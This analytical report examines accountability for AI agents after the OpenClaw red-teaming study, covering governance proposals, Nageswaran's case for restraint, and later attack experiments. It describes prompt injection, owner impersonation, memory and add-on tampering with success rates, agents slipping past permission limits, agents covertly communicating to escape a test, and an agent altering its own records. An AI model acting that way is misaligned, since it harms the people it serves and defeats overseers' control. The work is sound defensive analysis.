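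Tews and Kolpakov put more weight on law in *Web 4.0 and the Accountability Vacuum* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. They are especially worried about Conway, a project meant to let agents make payments in digital currency without human approval and to create and fund their own successors. They write that no statute establishes who would be liable for what a successor did.

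Tews and Kolpakov call for three urgent measures. Marketplaces for agent add-ons should be accountable for what they distribute, because attackers uploaded more than 1,100 malicious add-ons to OpenClaw's marketplace. The law should make clear who is liable when an agent uses a person's delegated credentials. Agents that handle regulated data or money should follow sector-specific rules. They say the "accountability vacuum" will follow if nobody intervenes. Their Conway example is harder than anything in the OpenClaw study, where every agent had a designated owner. If agents can create other agents, the record of who is responsible has to pass from each agent to the agents it creates.

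### What each measure would establish

An identity check connects a message to the person who sent it. It can rely on a permanent account number, as on Discord, or on a digital signature made with a secret key, and it does not have to reveal a name. When Shambaugh was looking for the owner of the Rathbun agent, he asked anyone claiming to be the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would have proved that the person controlled the agent while leaving them anonymous.

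Limited permissions keep an agent's powers close to what its owner meant to allow. Many services already support OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program partial access to an account without sharing the password. An owner could use it to let an agent read a calendar but not change it. IMDA recommends going further by keeping real credentials away from the agent. The agent sends a request containing a placeholder, and a separate program swaps in a real credential that covers only a narrow task and soon expires. The owner can withdraw the agent's authority by having that program stop supplying credentials.

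Such limits are hard to draw tightly. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, gives the example of an agent that has no access to email but discovers that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

Human approval connects a particular act to a person's decision. If software holds back an email until the owner approves it, the owner cannot later claim ignorance of it. IMDA recommends approval for steps such as making payments, deleting critical data and writing to outsiders on an organization's behalf. It wants software to enforce this where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its written instructions. Owners can test this by asking the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it shows them a preview and waits for approval.

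Action logs connect an act to the agent that performed it and to the messages that led up to it. According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so an owner could destroy the evidence by rebooting. A dishonest owner could also edit the logs. Mohanty describes a proposal called "AI Chain", which would record each step an agent takes and cryptographically link each record to the one before. Changing one record would break the links that follow it, although an owner could still rewrite the whole chain unless someone else kept a copy. Mohanty considers establishing what an agent did more urgent and more realistic than explaining why.

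An agent identifier helps an outsider trace an act to the agent and then to its owner, as a number plate does for a car. With one, Shambaugh could have contacted the owner, directly or through GitHub, on the first day. But identifiers work only if owners register truthfully and websites block agents without one. The Rathbun agent's owner wanted to stay anonymous and would probably have ignored a voluntary scheme, which supports Shambaugh's demand that platforms enforce the rules.

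A stop control lets the owner revoke an agent's authority, though it does not make that authority traceable. IMDA says the control must be somewhere the agent cannot reach, because an agent that can disable its own off switch "is not contained". The Rathbun agent's owner could apparently have shut it down at any time. A switch that only the owner can use does not protect other people from an owner who doesn't care, so a platform also needs the power to suspend an agent's account. The switch also makes the owner's conduct easier to judge, because an owner who can stop an agent but leaves it running for six days after an attack has chosen to do so.

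### What official and policy bodies have done

Shapira and colleagues' OpenClaw paper cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative of February 2026, so the initiative came before the paper and was not a response to it. In the same month, NIST asked the public, in the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how AI agents differ from other software agents, what risks worried people, and which standards could help manage agents' identities and access.

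NIST's project would look at logs that trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST intended to adapt existing standards, including OAuth, rather than write an entirely new framework.

This work was still at an early stage in late 2026. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity. Later that month, Fisher (2026) argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog. On October 27, eight months after the concept paper, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management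 Systems* (Booth, 2026) discussed the principles for designing such systems.

Parnes (2026), in the December 3 opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that NIST's AI safety playbook leaves the people whom agents harm "dangerously exposed". Identity standards alone would not answer that complaint, because they can help a victim find an agent's owner but do not repair the damage.

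The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has taken up the same problem. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group's recent meeting in San Francisco included a session on tracing delegation and interactions between agents.

Singapore has given owners the most practical advice. IMDA's case study of May 14, 2026 applies the country's governance framework for AI agents to OpenClaw and draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Its recommendations are voluntary. IMDA acknowledges that standard protocols for giving agents fine-grained access according to a person's role are still in development, so owners must assemble many of the controls themselves. IMDA does not cite the OpenClaw study but warns of the same weakness, that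 an agent in a shared channel may accept instructions from anyone there.

Mohanty's March 2026 paper does not discuss the study either. Mohanty was the lead writer of India's AI governance guidelines, but the paper gives his own views, not government policy. He recommends that leading AI companies and large deployers make voluntary commitments, including one to attribute each agent's actions to a particular person or legal entity. Independent bodies would check whether the companies kept these commitments.

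Mohanty interviewed people from AI companies and research organizations and found them divided over liability. Developers of the most advanced models wanted responsibility to fall "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which would usually mean their customers. They said they could see little of what customers did with agents, and their contracts prevented them from looking. Companies that deploy agents replied that the developers design the guardrails and determine how anyone can use the agents.

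Records may be necessary for assigning blame in many cases, but better records would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the facts imply. The same problem arises in Case 1 of the OpenClaw study, even though it has logs.

### Applying the measures to cases 8 and 10

An automatic check of the sender's account number would probably have prevented the takeover of Ash in case 8. Even without that check, tighter permissions would have prevented much of the damage. If Ash had been able to read its configuration but not change it, the impostor could not have given Ash a new name or administrator. Ash's memory would still have been at risk, because an agent has to be able to write to it.

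Human approval would have helped only if the request had gone somewhere the impostor could not answer it. Ash's request for confirmation in case 1 had no such safeguard.

Logs would have recorded the attack but not stopped it. An agent identifier would have helped even less, because it would have led to Wendler, the victim. If a record names only the agent and its owner, an impersonation looks like the owner's own act, so the log must also include the account behind each message. A stop control could have limited the damage once Wendler noticed. But the impostor also told Ash to shut down, and Ash complied. A stop control therefore needs its own identity check, or an attacker can use it to switch off someone else's agent.

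An identity check would not have helped in case 10, where Negev Taglicht used his own account. Tighter permissions would have prevented part of the harm. If Ash had lacked the power to remove people from the Discord server, Taglicht's list of banned members would have had no effect.

Human approval would probably have prevented most of the rest. Wendler would have seen that Ash was about to send Flux six manipulative emails and could have refused. But if Wendler had approved the link only when Ash first saved it, he might have seen a harmless document, because Taglicht added the "holidays" later. Software could deal with this by saving a fixed copy of the document and requiring new approval whenever the text changed.

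One of the holidays also let Ash send professional emails on request without asking permission. An attacker who can edit an agent's written rules can cancel an approval requirement in them more easily than one that separate software enforces, which supports IMDA's advice.

Logs and identifiers would only have helped people reconstruct the attack. An identifier on the emails to Flux would have led to Ash and then to Wendler, who had not written the instructions. To trace the attack to Taglicht, an investigator would also need to know which document Ash had read, what it contained at that moment and who had last edited it. A log of only the agent's actions would not include this information.

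### Privacy

Making agents traceable can also expose the people who use them. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Ordinary browsing records might show only visits to a few airlines, but a record of the agent's instructions would reveal the person's health, budget and job search. If the agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine what they knew about the person.

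Flanagan points out that a service can check whether an agent has authority to do something without learning who gave it that authority. This would protect people's privacy in ordinary transactions, but a victim such as Shambaugh eventually needs a person who can answer for the harm. As a compromise, websites could see only the agent's number, while a separate registry kept the owner's name and disclosed it under a court order. Hackers and governments would then have reason to want the registry's record of who owned which agent.

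Accountability does not always require naming someone in public. Shambaugh found clues to the anonymous owner's location but did not publish them, because he thought a witch hunt would be unproductive. He asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

### Cost and attention

Companies told Mohanty that human oversight at every step would make agents less efficient, so they preferred to involve people only in high-stakes decisions. People may also stop paying attention to approval requests, as many do with cookie notices on websites. An owner could then formally authorize a hundred requests without reading them, and the log would record each one as the owner's decision.

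IMDA likewise recommends letting agents handle low-risk work alone and requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps. But people can't always tell in advance which steps these are. The Rathbun agent's owner had told it to blog frequently, so publishing a post was routine. Requiring approval only for payments and deletions would not have stopped the attack on Shambaugh. Requiring it for every public post might have, but this owner had told the agent not to ask about replies to comments and would probably have switched the requirement off.

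### Agents that cannot tell instructions from data

The most serious technical objection is prompt injection, because an agent with a verified owner and valid permissions can still follow a stranger's instructions. Shapira and colleagues write that adding authentication does not remove this weakness. Authentication can confirm who sent an email without showing whether the model will treat a sentence in it as an order. In case 10, a log could have accurately recorded that Ash had permission for everything it did.

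One answer is to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed and to limit what they can gain. Shapira and colleagues mention Meta's "Rule of Two", which allows an agent to do any two of three things without supervision: read material from untrusted sources, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that can do all three, as Ash could, needs a human to oversee it.

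The rule does not rely on the model recognizing an attack, so it is more dependable than training the model to be suspicious. But people who use OpenClaw to manage their email would have to supervise the work they had hoped to hand over, because an agent that handles an inbox reads messages from strangers, has access to private correspondence and sends replies.

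## Nageswaran's case for holding back deployment

V. Anantha Nageswaran, Chief Economic Adviser to the Government of India, uses the OpenClaw study to argue that anyone who wants to deploy agents widely should first have to show that the agents are safe. His column *It's time to press pause* (Nageswaran, 2026) appeared on May 11 in the Indian business newspaper Mint. He questions the assumption behind identity checks, logs and permission limits, which is that people will go on using agents while these controls improve. On this view, responsibility begins with the decision to deploy, before any harm has occurred.

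An online repost of the column gives his official title and has no note that the views are personal. But he does not announce any government policy in the column, and his office advises on the economy and does not regulate AI.

### The argument

Nageswaran starts from the statement by Shapira and colleagues in the paper that red-teaming suits the search for "unknown unknowns". He takes this to mean failures that nobody can work out in theory and that appear only when people attack agents in use. He thinks the study found such failures. In his account, they arose when a language model had tools, a memory, delegated authority and several people talking to it at once, and in several cases no single design decision caused them.

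He then borrows a theory of industrial accidents, according to which some systems eventually fail catastrophically because of how they are built. He believes networks of AI agents are such systems, and that people should expect more failures of unknown kinds as agents spread.

Governments usually respond to findings like these with rules. Nageswaran lists several, including tiered authorization, audit logs, liability, mandatory incident reports and separate regulation for agents that can act in the real world. He considers them necessary, but he thinks rules can deal only with failures that people can discover beforehand. He calls these failures "the discoverable edge of a territory whose full extent is invisible".

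Nageswaran concludes that "the burden of proof lies with deployment, not with restraint". A company can now generally release an agent unless a law or a regulator stops it, even if the evidence about the agent's safety is inconclusive. Under Nageswaran's rule, inconclusive evidence would be a reason to wait.

### Normal accidents

The theory comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who developed it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania where part of a reactor core melted. It applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time or slack for anyone to step in.

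A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom disrupts another. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow called serious accidents "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Such accidents may be rare, but they will happen sooner or later even if nobody is unusually careless. Chris Clearfield and András Tilcsik, who popularized the theory in their 2018 book *Meltdown*, call this combination the "danger zone", and Nageswaran places AI agents in it.

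Nageswaran's main example is the 2008 financial crisis. He writes that every institution was regulated and every financial instrument complied with the rules, yet their interaction produced a catastrophe too fast for anyone to prevent. This overstates how well regulated finance was. Many mortgage lenders and investment firms escaped the supervision that ordinary banks faced, and the official US inquiry concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable. The crisis illustrates well how losses spread between connected firms, but it is a poor example of rules failing when everybody followed them.

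Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) opens with a fictional example set in July 2028, when a minor bug disables a major internet provider. Many companies have agents that automatically rent servers from other cloud firms when their usual service fails, and these agents all do so at once. Agents at the cloud firms react to the sudden demand, and the trouble spreads until hundreds of people have died. Renting a spare server is sensible for one company but dangerous when thousands of agents do it in the same minute.

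The OpenClaw study provides some evidence of complexity. In case 4, Flux mistook its own messages for a twin's because of how the shared Discord channel labeled them. Shapira and colleagues write that this kind of confusion has no equivalent when an agent works alone, and that common tests don't cover it.

The evidence of tight coupling is weaker. Nageswaran writes that a compromised agent spreads its corruption "at machine speed". In case 10, Ash shared the planted constitution with Jarvis unprompted, but the paper doesn't describe Jarvis doing any harm afterward. The attacker also had to remind Ash to check the constitution before Ash acted on the "holidays". In case 7, Ash's owner had more than an hour to intervene. People mostly had time to react with six agents in one laboratory, but they might not with a much larger network.

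The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, has since applied Perrow's idea to a more serious event, the break-in at Hugging Face. It reports that OpenAI's agents secretly communicated through message boards, and that Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it. The agents' route out of the test was complex in Perrow's sense, since nobody had planned for it. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and a person can be held to account for that decision however complicated the later events were.

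Perrow's theory does not by itself determine what to do about a dangerous system. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power but to keep aviation and chemical plants and make them safer. His judgment depended on how bad an accident could be and how much society would lose without the technology. A system can also become less complex or less tightly coupled. For example, if OpenClaw had held every destructive command for an hour and notified the owner, then Chris Wendler could have canceled the reset in case 1.

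### What Nageswaran asks for

The column's one firm request is for long, systematic testing before agents are widely used where mistakes have serious consequences. Testers would attack the agents in sandboxes, in many contexts, and the people in charge would have to be committed to acting on the results.

Nageswaran's stricter request is conditional. He argues that agents in their current form should not be broadly deployed if testing shows that their possible failures are too many and too unpredictable, and the consequences too severe and irreversible. He writes that the study "begins to suggest" this, but does not claim that it is established. He is not asking for a permanent ban, and his request would not stop research or small trials. The headline and closing line, which call for a literal pause, sound more sweeping than the request.

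He does not specify how long the tests should last, who should judge the results, or how many failures would be too many. "Broad deployment" is also hard to apply to software that anyone can install at home. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. Some accounts may have been duplicates or inactive, but private use was probably spreading before any testing regime could have begun. A government could enforce Nageswaran's rule much more easily against hospitals, banks and its own departments, where failures are also more serious.

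Nageswaran compares agents with aircraft and medicines. He writes that aviation regulators do not certify an aircraft by flying it briefly and noting what goes wrong, and that drug regulators do not approve a medicine after a two-week trial. The standards are high because the people harmed by a mistake "had no say in the decision to deploy". This is the best part of the comparison, and case 2 supports it, because the people whose emails Ash gave away had not chosen to trust an AI agent.

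The comparison with aircraft and medicines is looser in other respects. A regulator approves a particular aircraft design or medicine for stated uses, but an agent has no fixed use and can change whenever the provider updates the model or the owner installs a new tool. It would be hard to decide which of these changes required new testing.

Neither industry eliminates unknown failures before release. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, then grounded it in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Drug companies sometimes withdraw a medicine because a rare side effect appears only after millions of people have taken it. Both therefore combine testing with incident reports, investigations and the power to withdraw a product, the kind of governance that Nageswaran considers only a partial answer.

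### Errors in the column

Several of the column's facts differ from the study's records, though some of the errors began with the study. Nageswaran writes that the researchers broke the agents 11 times. The paper's abstract mentions 11 case studies, but in case 9 one agent taught another to download research papers. On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues count ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behavior, including case 9. Nageswaran also says all 11 breaches happened during two weeks of testing, but case 11 happened after that period. His argument does not depend on the exact number of breaches.

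The column says agents looped "for nine days", the figure that the first version of "Agents of Chaos" gave for the exchange between Ash and Flux. The authors later corrected this, saying the exchange lasted about an hour on February 8. The test ended nine days after that date, so the first figure may have come from assuming the exchange continued until then.

This correction does affect the argument. In the first version, the exchange ran for over a week before the owner intervened, but in the revised version the agents ended it themselves by canceling the scheduled tasks that kept it going. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that agents run out of control until a person stops them. The two endless background programs that Ash left running in case 4 are better evidence.

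Nageswaran also writes that agents "wiped email servers", but only Ash did anything like this, and it wiped only its local email software. This error, too, stems partly from inconsistent wording in the first version of the paper. Shapira and colleagues still use "mail server" on the project's website.

The "private medical records" mentioned in the column belonged to an invented person, and the "defamatory messages" named a biblical villain. This makes the study weaker evidence of severe and irreversible harm, which is one of Nageswaran's conditions for holding agents back. It weakens the call for testing less, because an agent that gives a stranger a fictional patient's details could do the same with a real patient's, and tests are meant to reveal this using fictional data.

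### Whether anyone predicted the failures

The most important error is the claim that "nobody predicted" the failures, because the argument from unknown unknowns depends on it. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work on several of them. One group had found circular exchanges in seven multi-agent systems. Another had used prompt injection to put agents into endless loops, succeeding more than 80 percent of the time. In 2023, researchers had shown that attackers could take over applications built on language models by hiding instructions in outside material, the method used in case 10.

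The paper also compares its cases with the security organization OWASP's 2025 list of ten common weaknesses in such applications. Five of the ten correspond to failures in the study, including prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and giving a model too much power to act.

Nageswaran also notes that the researchers did not arrive with a fixed list of vulnerabilities to test. They did, however, have definite ideas about what might break. Each case in the paper begins with an objective, such as finding out whether someone who impersonates the owner gains the owner's powers. The researchers call cases 12 to 16 "failed" attempts because the agents did not misbehave as expected.

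The study mostly found unexpected examples of familiar kinds of failure. Case 1 began as a test of whether Ash would reveal a non-owner's secret to its owner, and it ended with Ash disabling its own email. Researchers knew that agents with wide permissions could take destructive steps, but nobody seems to have foreseen that a promise of secrecy would lead to this one.

Negligence depends on foreseeability, so a truly unforeseeable failure could leave the victim without compensation. That would be a good reason to demand proof of safety before a company releases an agent. If the general kind of failure was already known, the victim has a better claim, and the company has less excuse for releasing the agent without precautions.

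Nageswaran could reach much the same conclusion without appealing to unknown unknowns. A hospital that gives an agent access to patient records is accepting the risk of prompt injection, a known weakness that nobody has fully fixed. The case for waiting is easier to defend on that basis because researchers have repeatedly demonstrated the weakness.

### From unknown risks to restraint

Every new technology has risks that nobody has thought of, so unknown risks alone cannot justify holding one back. The same reasoning would have stopped aircraft and medicines, and it could even count against keeping the old way of doing things, which may also have undiscovered faults. Nageswaran gives three reasons to treat agents differently: harm can spread quickly, some of it may be irreversible, and much of it falls on people who never agreed to the risk. These reasons apply far more to an agent that moves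 money for a bank than to one that sorts newsletters, which supports his focus on high-consequence uses.

Rules can also work against failures that nobody has discovered yet, because a limit on what an agent can do works whatever the cause of the failure. Tighter permissions, for example, would have protected Ash's configuration in case 8 against a new trick as well as a familiar one. Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of carelessness, can likewise cover a failure that nobody foresaw. Nageswaran could answer that limits have gaps too, since an agent may find a permitted action with a forbidden effect. That is a reason to test the limits, but governance can still reduce some unknown risks.

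A third difficulty is that the study provides no failure rates. Ten serious failures would be alarming in twenty attempts but much less so in twenty thousand. Whether to deploy agents should depend on how often they cause harm as well as how bad the harm can be. Nageswaran's best reply is that if nobody knows the rate, somebody should measure it before agents spread, and the companies that want to deploy them have the money and access to do so.

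Testing can provide such numbers, within limits. If an agent completes *n* independent, representative tasks without a serious failure, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its rate of serious failure is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 such tasks, for example, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. But at that rate, agents handling a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day, which shows why Nageswaran worries about moving from six agents to millions.

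Statisticians can estimate how much a test has missed. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once by the total number of failures. The result approximates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If testers had recorded 200 failures, and ten kinds had occurred only once, that chance would be about 5 percent. A regulator could require testing to continue until the figure was low. The method would not work on the OpenClaw study, because the researchers selected cases to illustrate different problems.

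Both calculations hold only if real use resembles the test. Attackers look for situations the testers left out, so the true risk may be higher. But if the possible failures are as unlimited as Nageswaran believes, no amount of testing could prove an agent safe, and his demand for proof would amount to a ban. He could avoid this by asking instead for evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable, though someone would then have to decide how much risk is tolerable.

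Waiting can do harm too, which Nageswaran does not weigh in his column. While an agent that could help an understaffed clinic answer patients spends years in testing, patients who go without that help may also suffer irreversible harm. The harm from waiting may seem especially great in India. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) point out that the country is not yet developing the most advanced AI, and they consider wider adoption and managing its consequences a more immediate concern. Nageswaran could reply that he would delay only high-consequence uses, but some of the largest benefits may come from those uses.

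A common compromise is staged release, in which a company starts with a few users and narrow permissions, then extends both as evidence accumulates. This also exposes the agent to real users, who do things testers would not think of. A test made up only of attacks could have missed the agent that kept answering the same emails after a harmless instruction.

Under Perrow's theory, small trials can miss dangers that come from many connected agents reacting to one another. A trial with a hundred users may go well and reveal nothing about a network of millions. The fictional server shortage of 2028 would not have appeared in a trial at one company. A sandbox would probably miss it for the same reason, so the objection also applies to Nageswaran's proposal. Limiting how quickly agents can act on one another's output would help with either approach.

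Shapira and colleagues take a milder position than Nageswaran. Like him, they want testers to find weaknesses before large-scale deployment, but they also write that safety evaluation "must accompany agent deployment from the outset", which allows evaluation and deployment to happen at the same time. They add that they do not claim the failures are irreparable. Nageswaran's proposal and a careful staged release both begin with limited use. But when the evidence is unclear, a company in charge of its own release can go ahead, whereas Nageswaran would make it wait until it had shown that the next step was safe.

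### The conversation with an AI assistant

While preparing the column, Nageswaran discussed the study at length with an unnamed AI assistant and pressed it on what the findings meant for governance. He writes that its answers were fluent and detailed but consistently left out the possibility that unknown risks might justify restraint or even a halt. When he challenged it, the assistant acknowledged the omission and attributed it to training data that overwhelmingly treats AI development as progress, with risks to be managed, and to a "structural interest" in avoiding disruptive conclusions.

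Nageswaran calls this "the paper's deepest finding", but the paper contains no such exchange. Case 6, in which the provider's service cut off Quinn's answers, comes closest. It shows that a provider can influence what an agent tells its owner, but not that providers have biased their models against restraint on AI.

In his conversation, one assistant did not suggest an option that he considered obvious. This matters if officials use such tools to prepare policy, because omissions can mislead them. But he had asked about governance, so it is not surprising that the assistant kept to that subject. The column does not include his questions or a transcript, so readers cannot tell how far his wording shaped the answers.

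The assistant's confession is much weaker evidence. Language models often agree when a user pushes back, as Ash repeatedly did in case 7. A model also cannot directly observe how its training shaped its answers, so its explanation may be only a plausible story. Nageswaran himself writes that the causes of the bias are "inaccessible to their own introspection". If he is right, the assistant's account cannot confirm those causes.

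Researchers could test the suspicion properly by giving several models the same evidence of harm, attributing it to an AI agent in half of the trials and to a new pesticide in the other half, and counting how often each model recommended holding the product back. They would need neutral questions and many repetitions. A consistent difference would support Nageswaran's claim but would not strengthen his case for restraint, which depends on the risks of agents and not on what models recommend.

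### Other Indian commentary

The Times of India covered the study on March 4, two months before the column, under a headline about agents that leak secrets and wipe systems. Shapira and colleagues list the article among their press coverage. Much of the later Indian commentary responded to that summer's break-ins and did not discuss the study.

ThePrint's *We need an AI pause button. It's time to stop and think* (2026) comes closest to Nageswaran's headline, but for a different reason. It objects to the rush to invest endless money in AI without considering the effects on society. That objection is separate from the questions of whether agents work safely and whether they need the tests that Nageswaran proposes.

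Other writers concentrated on the agents' behavior. Vatsa's NDTV opinion piece *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares a powerful agent without adequate control to Ravana, a king in Hindu mythology whose strength turned into tyranny. Ravana chose to become a tyrant, so the comparison makes it easy to forget the people who gave the agent its powers. Tewari's Asian Age column *Agentic AI* (2026) cites the agent that invented identities during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and altered its earlier records when people challenged it. Such tampering is a practical reason to keep logs where an agent cannot edit them, and it would matter to any regulator who relied on test records as proof of safety.

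Founding Fuel's *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026) asks whether India's ability to govern agents is keeping up with its rapid adoption of them. A shortfall would be a problem for both sides, because a country without enough skilled inspectors would struggle to enforce rules on logs and permissions and to judge whether a company had met Nageswaran's burden of proof.

In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) trace the agents' behavior to unchecked training runs and call for independent checks on systems and tiered rules for access. Nageswaran leaves open who should judge the evidence, and independent checks would settle that question. Tiered access would let low-risk uses continue while dangerous ones waited. Mohanty's proposals from Madras, by contrast, begin with voluntary commitments by companies.

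*AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, whose department includes Nageswaran's office, also warned that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation. It also reports calls from experts for stronger safeguards, testing and accountability. Sitharaman's examples are mostly deliberate crimes. Testing could show how easily an agent helps with them, but a criminal running an agent at home would not wait for approval.

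## What later evidence says about the points in dispute

Some of the disagreement over who is responsible when an agent does harm is about facts. Peter Steinberger blames the lab's unusual set-up for the damage in the OpenClaw study. Shapira and colleagues think some of the weaknesses are fundamental, and Nageswaran expects failures to hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Researchers have since tested parts of each claim, mostly in laboratories. Laboratory tests can measure how often agents fail, but only in situations the testers chose. Reports from ordinary users show what happens in other situations, without showing how often agents fail in them.

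### Agents with a single user

Steinberger objected that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person, while the lab let many people talk to each agent. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested a setup closer to the intended use. They ran OpenClaw on a single Mac Mini and connected it to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and the computer's files. An automated program sent the agent messages through Telegram, one of the chat apps that owners use to talk to their agents.

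The researchers wrote 12 scenarios, half about leaks of private information and half about acts that are hard to reverse, such as paying out money or destroying data. They tried each scenario with four language models. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking anyone, and they confirmed the action with external checks, such as whether Stripe had issued a refund. If the agent refused, stalled or asked for confirmation, they counted the attack as a failure. By that standard, case 1 might have counted as safe, because Ash asked Natalie Shapira to confirm the reset. The figures may therefore leave out cases in which an agent asks the wrong person.

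The agent carried out the harmful action in 10.0 to 36.7 percent of runs, depending on the model, even when the researchers had not tampered with the files it keeps between sessions. In separate tests, they altered its memory, altered the files that describe its character, owner and rules, or installed a harmful add-on. The table shows how often the harmful action succeeded, in percent.

| Model | Files untouched | Altered memory | Altered character and rules | Harmful add-on |
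|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0 | 44.2 | 33.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7 | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |

The first column comes from 12 scenarios, each run five times per model, so the 10 percent for Opus means six harmful actions in 60 runs. Even if all 60 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 20 percent. The researchers also designed every scenario around a possible harm, so the figure doesn't measure how often an agent does damage on an ordinary day.

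The other columns show what happens once an attacker has got a message to the agent or a harmful add-on onto the owner's computer. The four models accepted between 87.5 and 100 percent of the false memories that reached them, but the test did not measure how often a stranger could reach a private agent. An owner who keeps strangers out and installs few add-ons should face a lower risk than the table shows.

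Steinberger is therefore right that the number of users matters. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* also treats other users as a greater danger on a shared installation than on a private one. But hostile instructions can reach a private agent too, according to OpenClaw's own advice, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the agent will often act on such instructions once it has stored them. This weakens the argument that the damage came only from owners using OpenClaw in a way its maintainers had warned against.

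An agent can also harm its only user when there is no attacker. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang et al., 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's entire inbox, apparently the same accident that happened to Summer Yue of Meta. Yue blamed a setting she had misconfigured, but according to the paper, the agent had lost the user's instruction not to delete any emails. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent automatically shortened a very long conversation, and the instruction was in the part it dropped.

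The two explanations lead to different conclusions about blame. An owner can be expected to check her settings, particularly if she is an expert, but she has little reason to suspect that a plain instruction not to delete anything will disappear. The framework developers could have stored such instructions where the shortening would not affect them. Both causes may have contributed. The logs from that day would show whether the instruction was still in the model's input when the deletions began.

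A better test of Steinberger's objection would change only the set-up. Researchers could send the same tasks and hostile emails to agents with OpenClaw's recommended settings, its default settings and the lab's settings, and count every attempt. They would need about 430 runs in each group, many more than Wang and colleagues made, to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 10 percent failure rate from a 5 percent one by the usual statistical standard. If the failures nearly vanished under the recommended settings, it would be fairer to blame owners who ignored those settings, but if the failures continued, the maintainers could not rely so heavily on their warnings.

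### Better models and better software

Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in how agents are built rather than in any particular model, but their figures only partly support this. Altered memories led to harm about half as often with Opus 4.6 as with Sonnet 4.5, although the same company trained both. Providers can evidently make a large difference, which counts against the view that the outcome depends only on the owner's settings. Still, tampering more than tripled the rate for Opus too.

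The evidence for a structural weakness is strongest for add-ons. An add-on can include code that runs directly on the owner's computer and that the model never reads, so better training cannot teach the model to refuse it. Tampering through such code was the most successful kind against Opus, the model that otherwise resisted best.

A structural weakness may still be fixable, but someone other than the provider may have to fix it. The people who run OpenClaw's marketplace could examine add-ons before distributing them, and the framework could run their code in a sandbox. Ying and colleagues write that the marketplace had no rigorous vetting of add-ons when they studied it. These results seem to strengthen Tews and Kolpakov's demand that marketplaces be held responsible for what they distribute.

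Wang and colleagues also tested several defenses on Sonnet 4.5, because it had been the easiest to attack. The best was an add-on that makes the agent go through a checklist before it acts, including whether the action matches the user's intention and can be reversed. With the agent's files untouched, harmful actions fell from 26.7 to 1.7 percent of runs. With an altered memory they fell from 89.2 to 17.5 percent, and with altered rules from 85.4 to 9.2 percent. With harmful add-ons, the rate was still 63.8 percent.

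Written warnings helped less. When the researchers added safety principles to the agent's instructions, attacks after tampering succeeded about 60 percent of the time on average. Adding safety facts to its memory, for example that refunds are irreversible, brought the average to about 50 percent.

Installing the checklist made little difference by itself, because the agent did not consult it unprompted. It had to be loaded at the start of each session. Few private owners would know this, but the maintainers could load a checklist for everyone by default. A claimant in a product liability case could present that default as a safer design that was available at little cost, though a court would first want to know how often the checklist interfered with legitimate work.

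Another defense was to instruct the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory, character or rules. Across the four models, the share of planted changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 percent. But the agents also went from saving every harmless update, such as a contact's details, to saving only about 6 percent.

Wang and colleagues see a basic conflict here between keeping an agent safe and letting it learn. The conflict may be milder than their figures suggest, because an owner can still approve a waiting update, though doing so takes time and attention. The result suggests that building human approval into agents would make them safer but less convenient.

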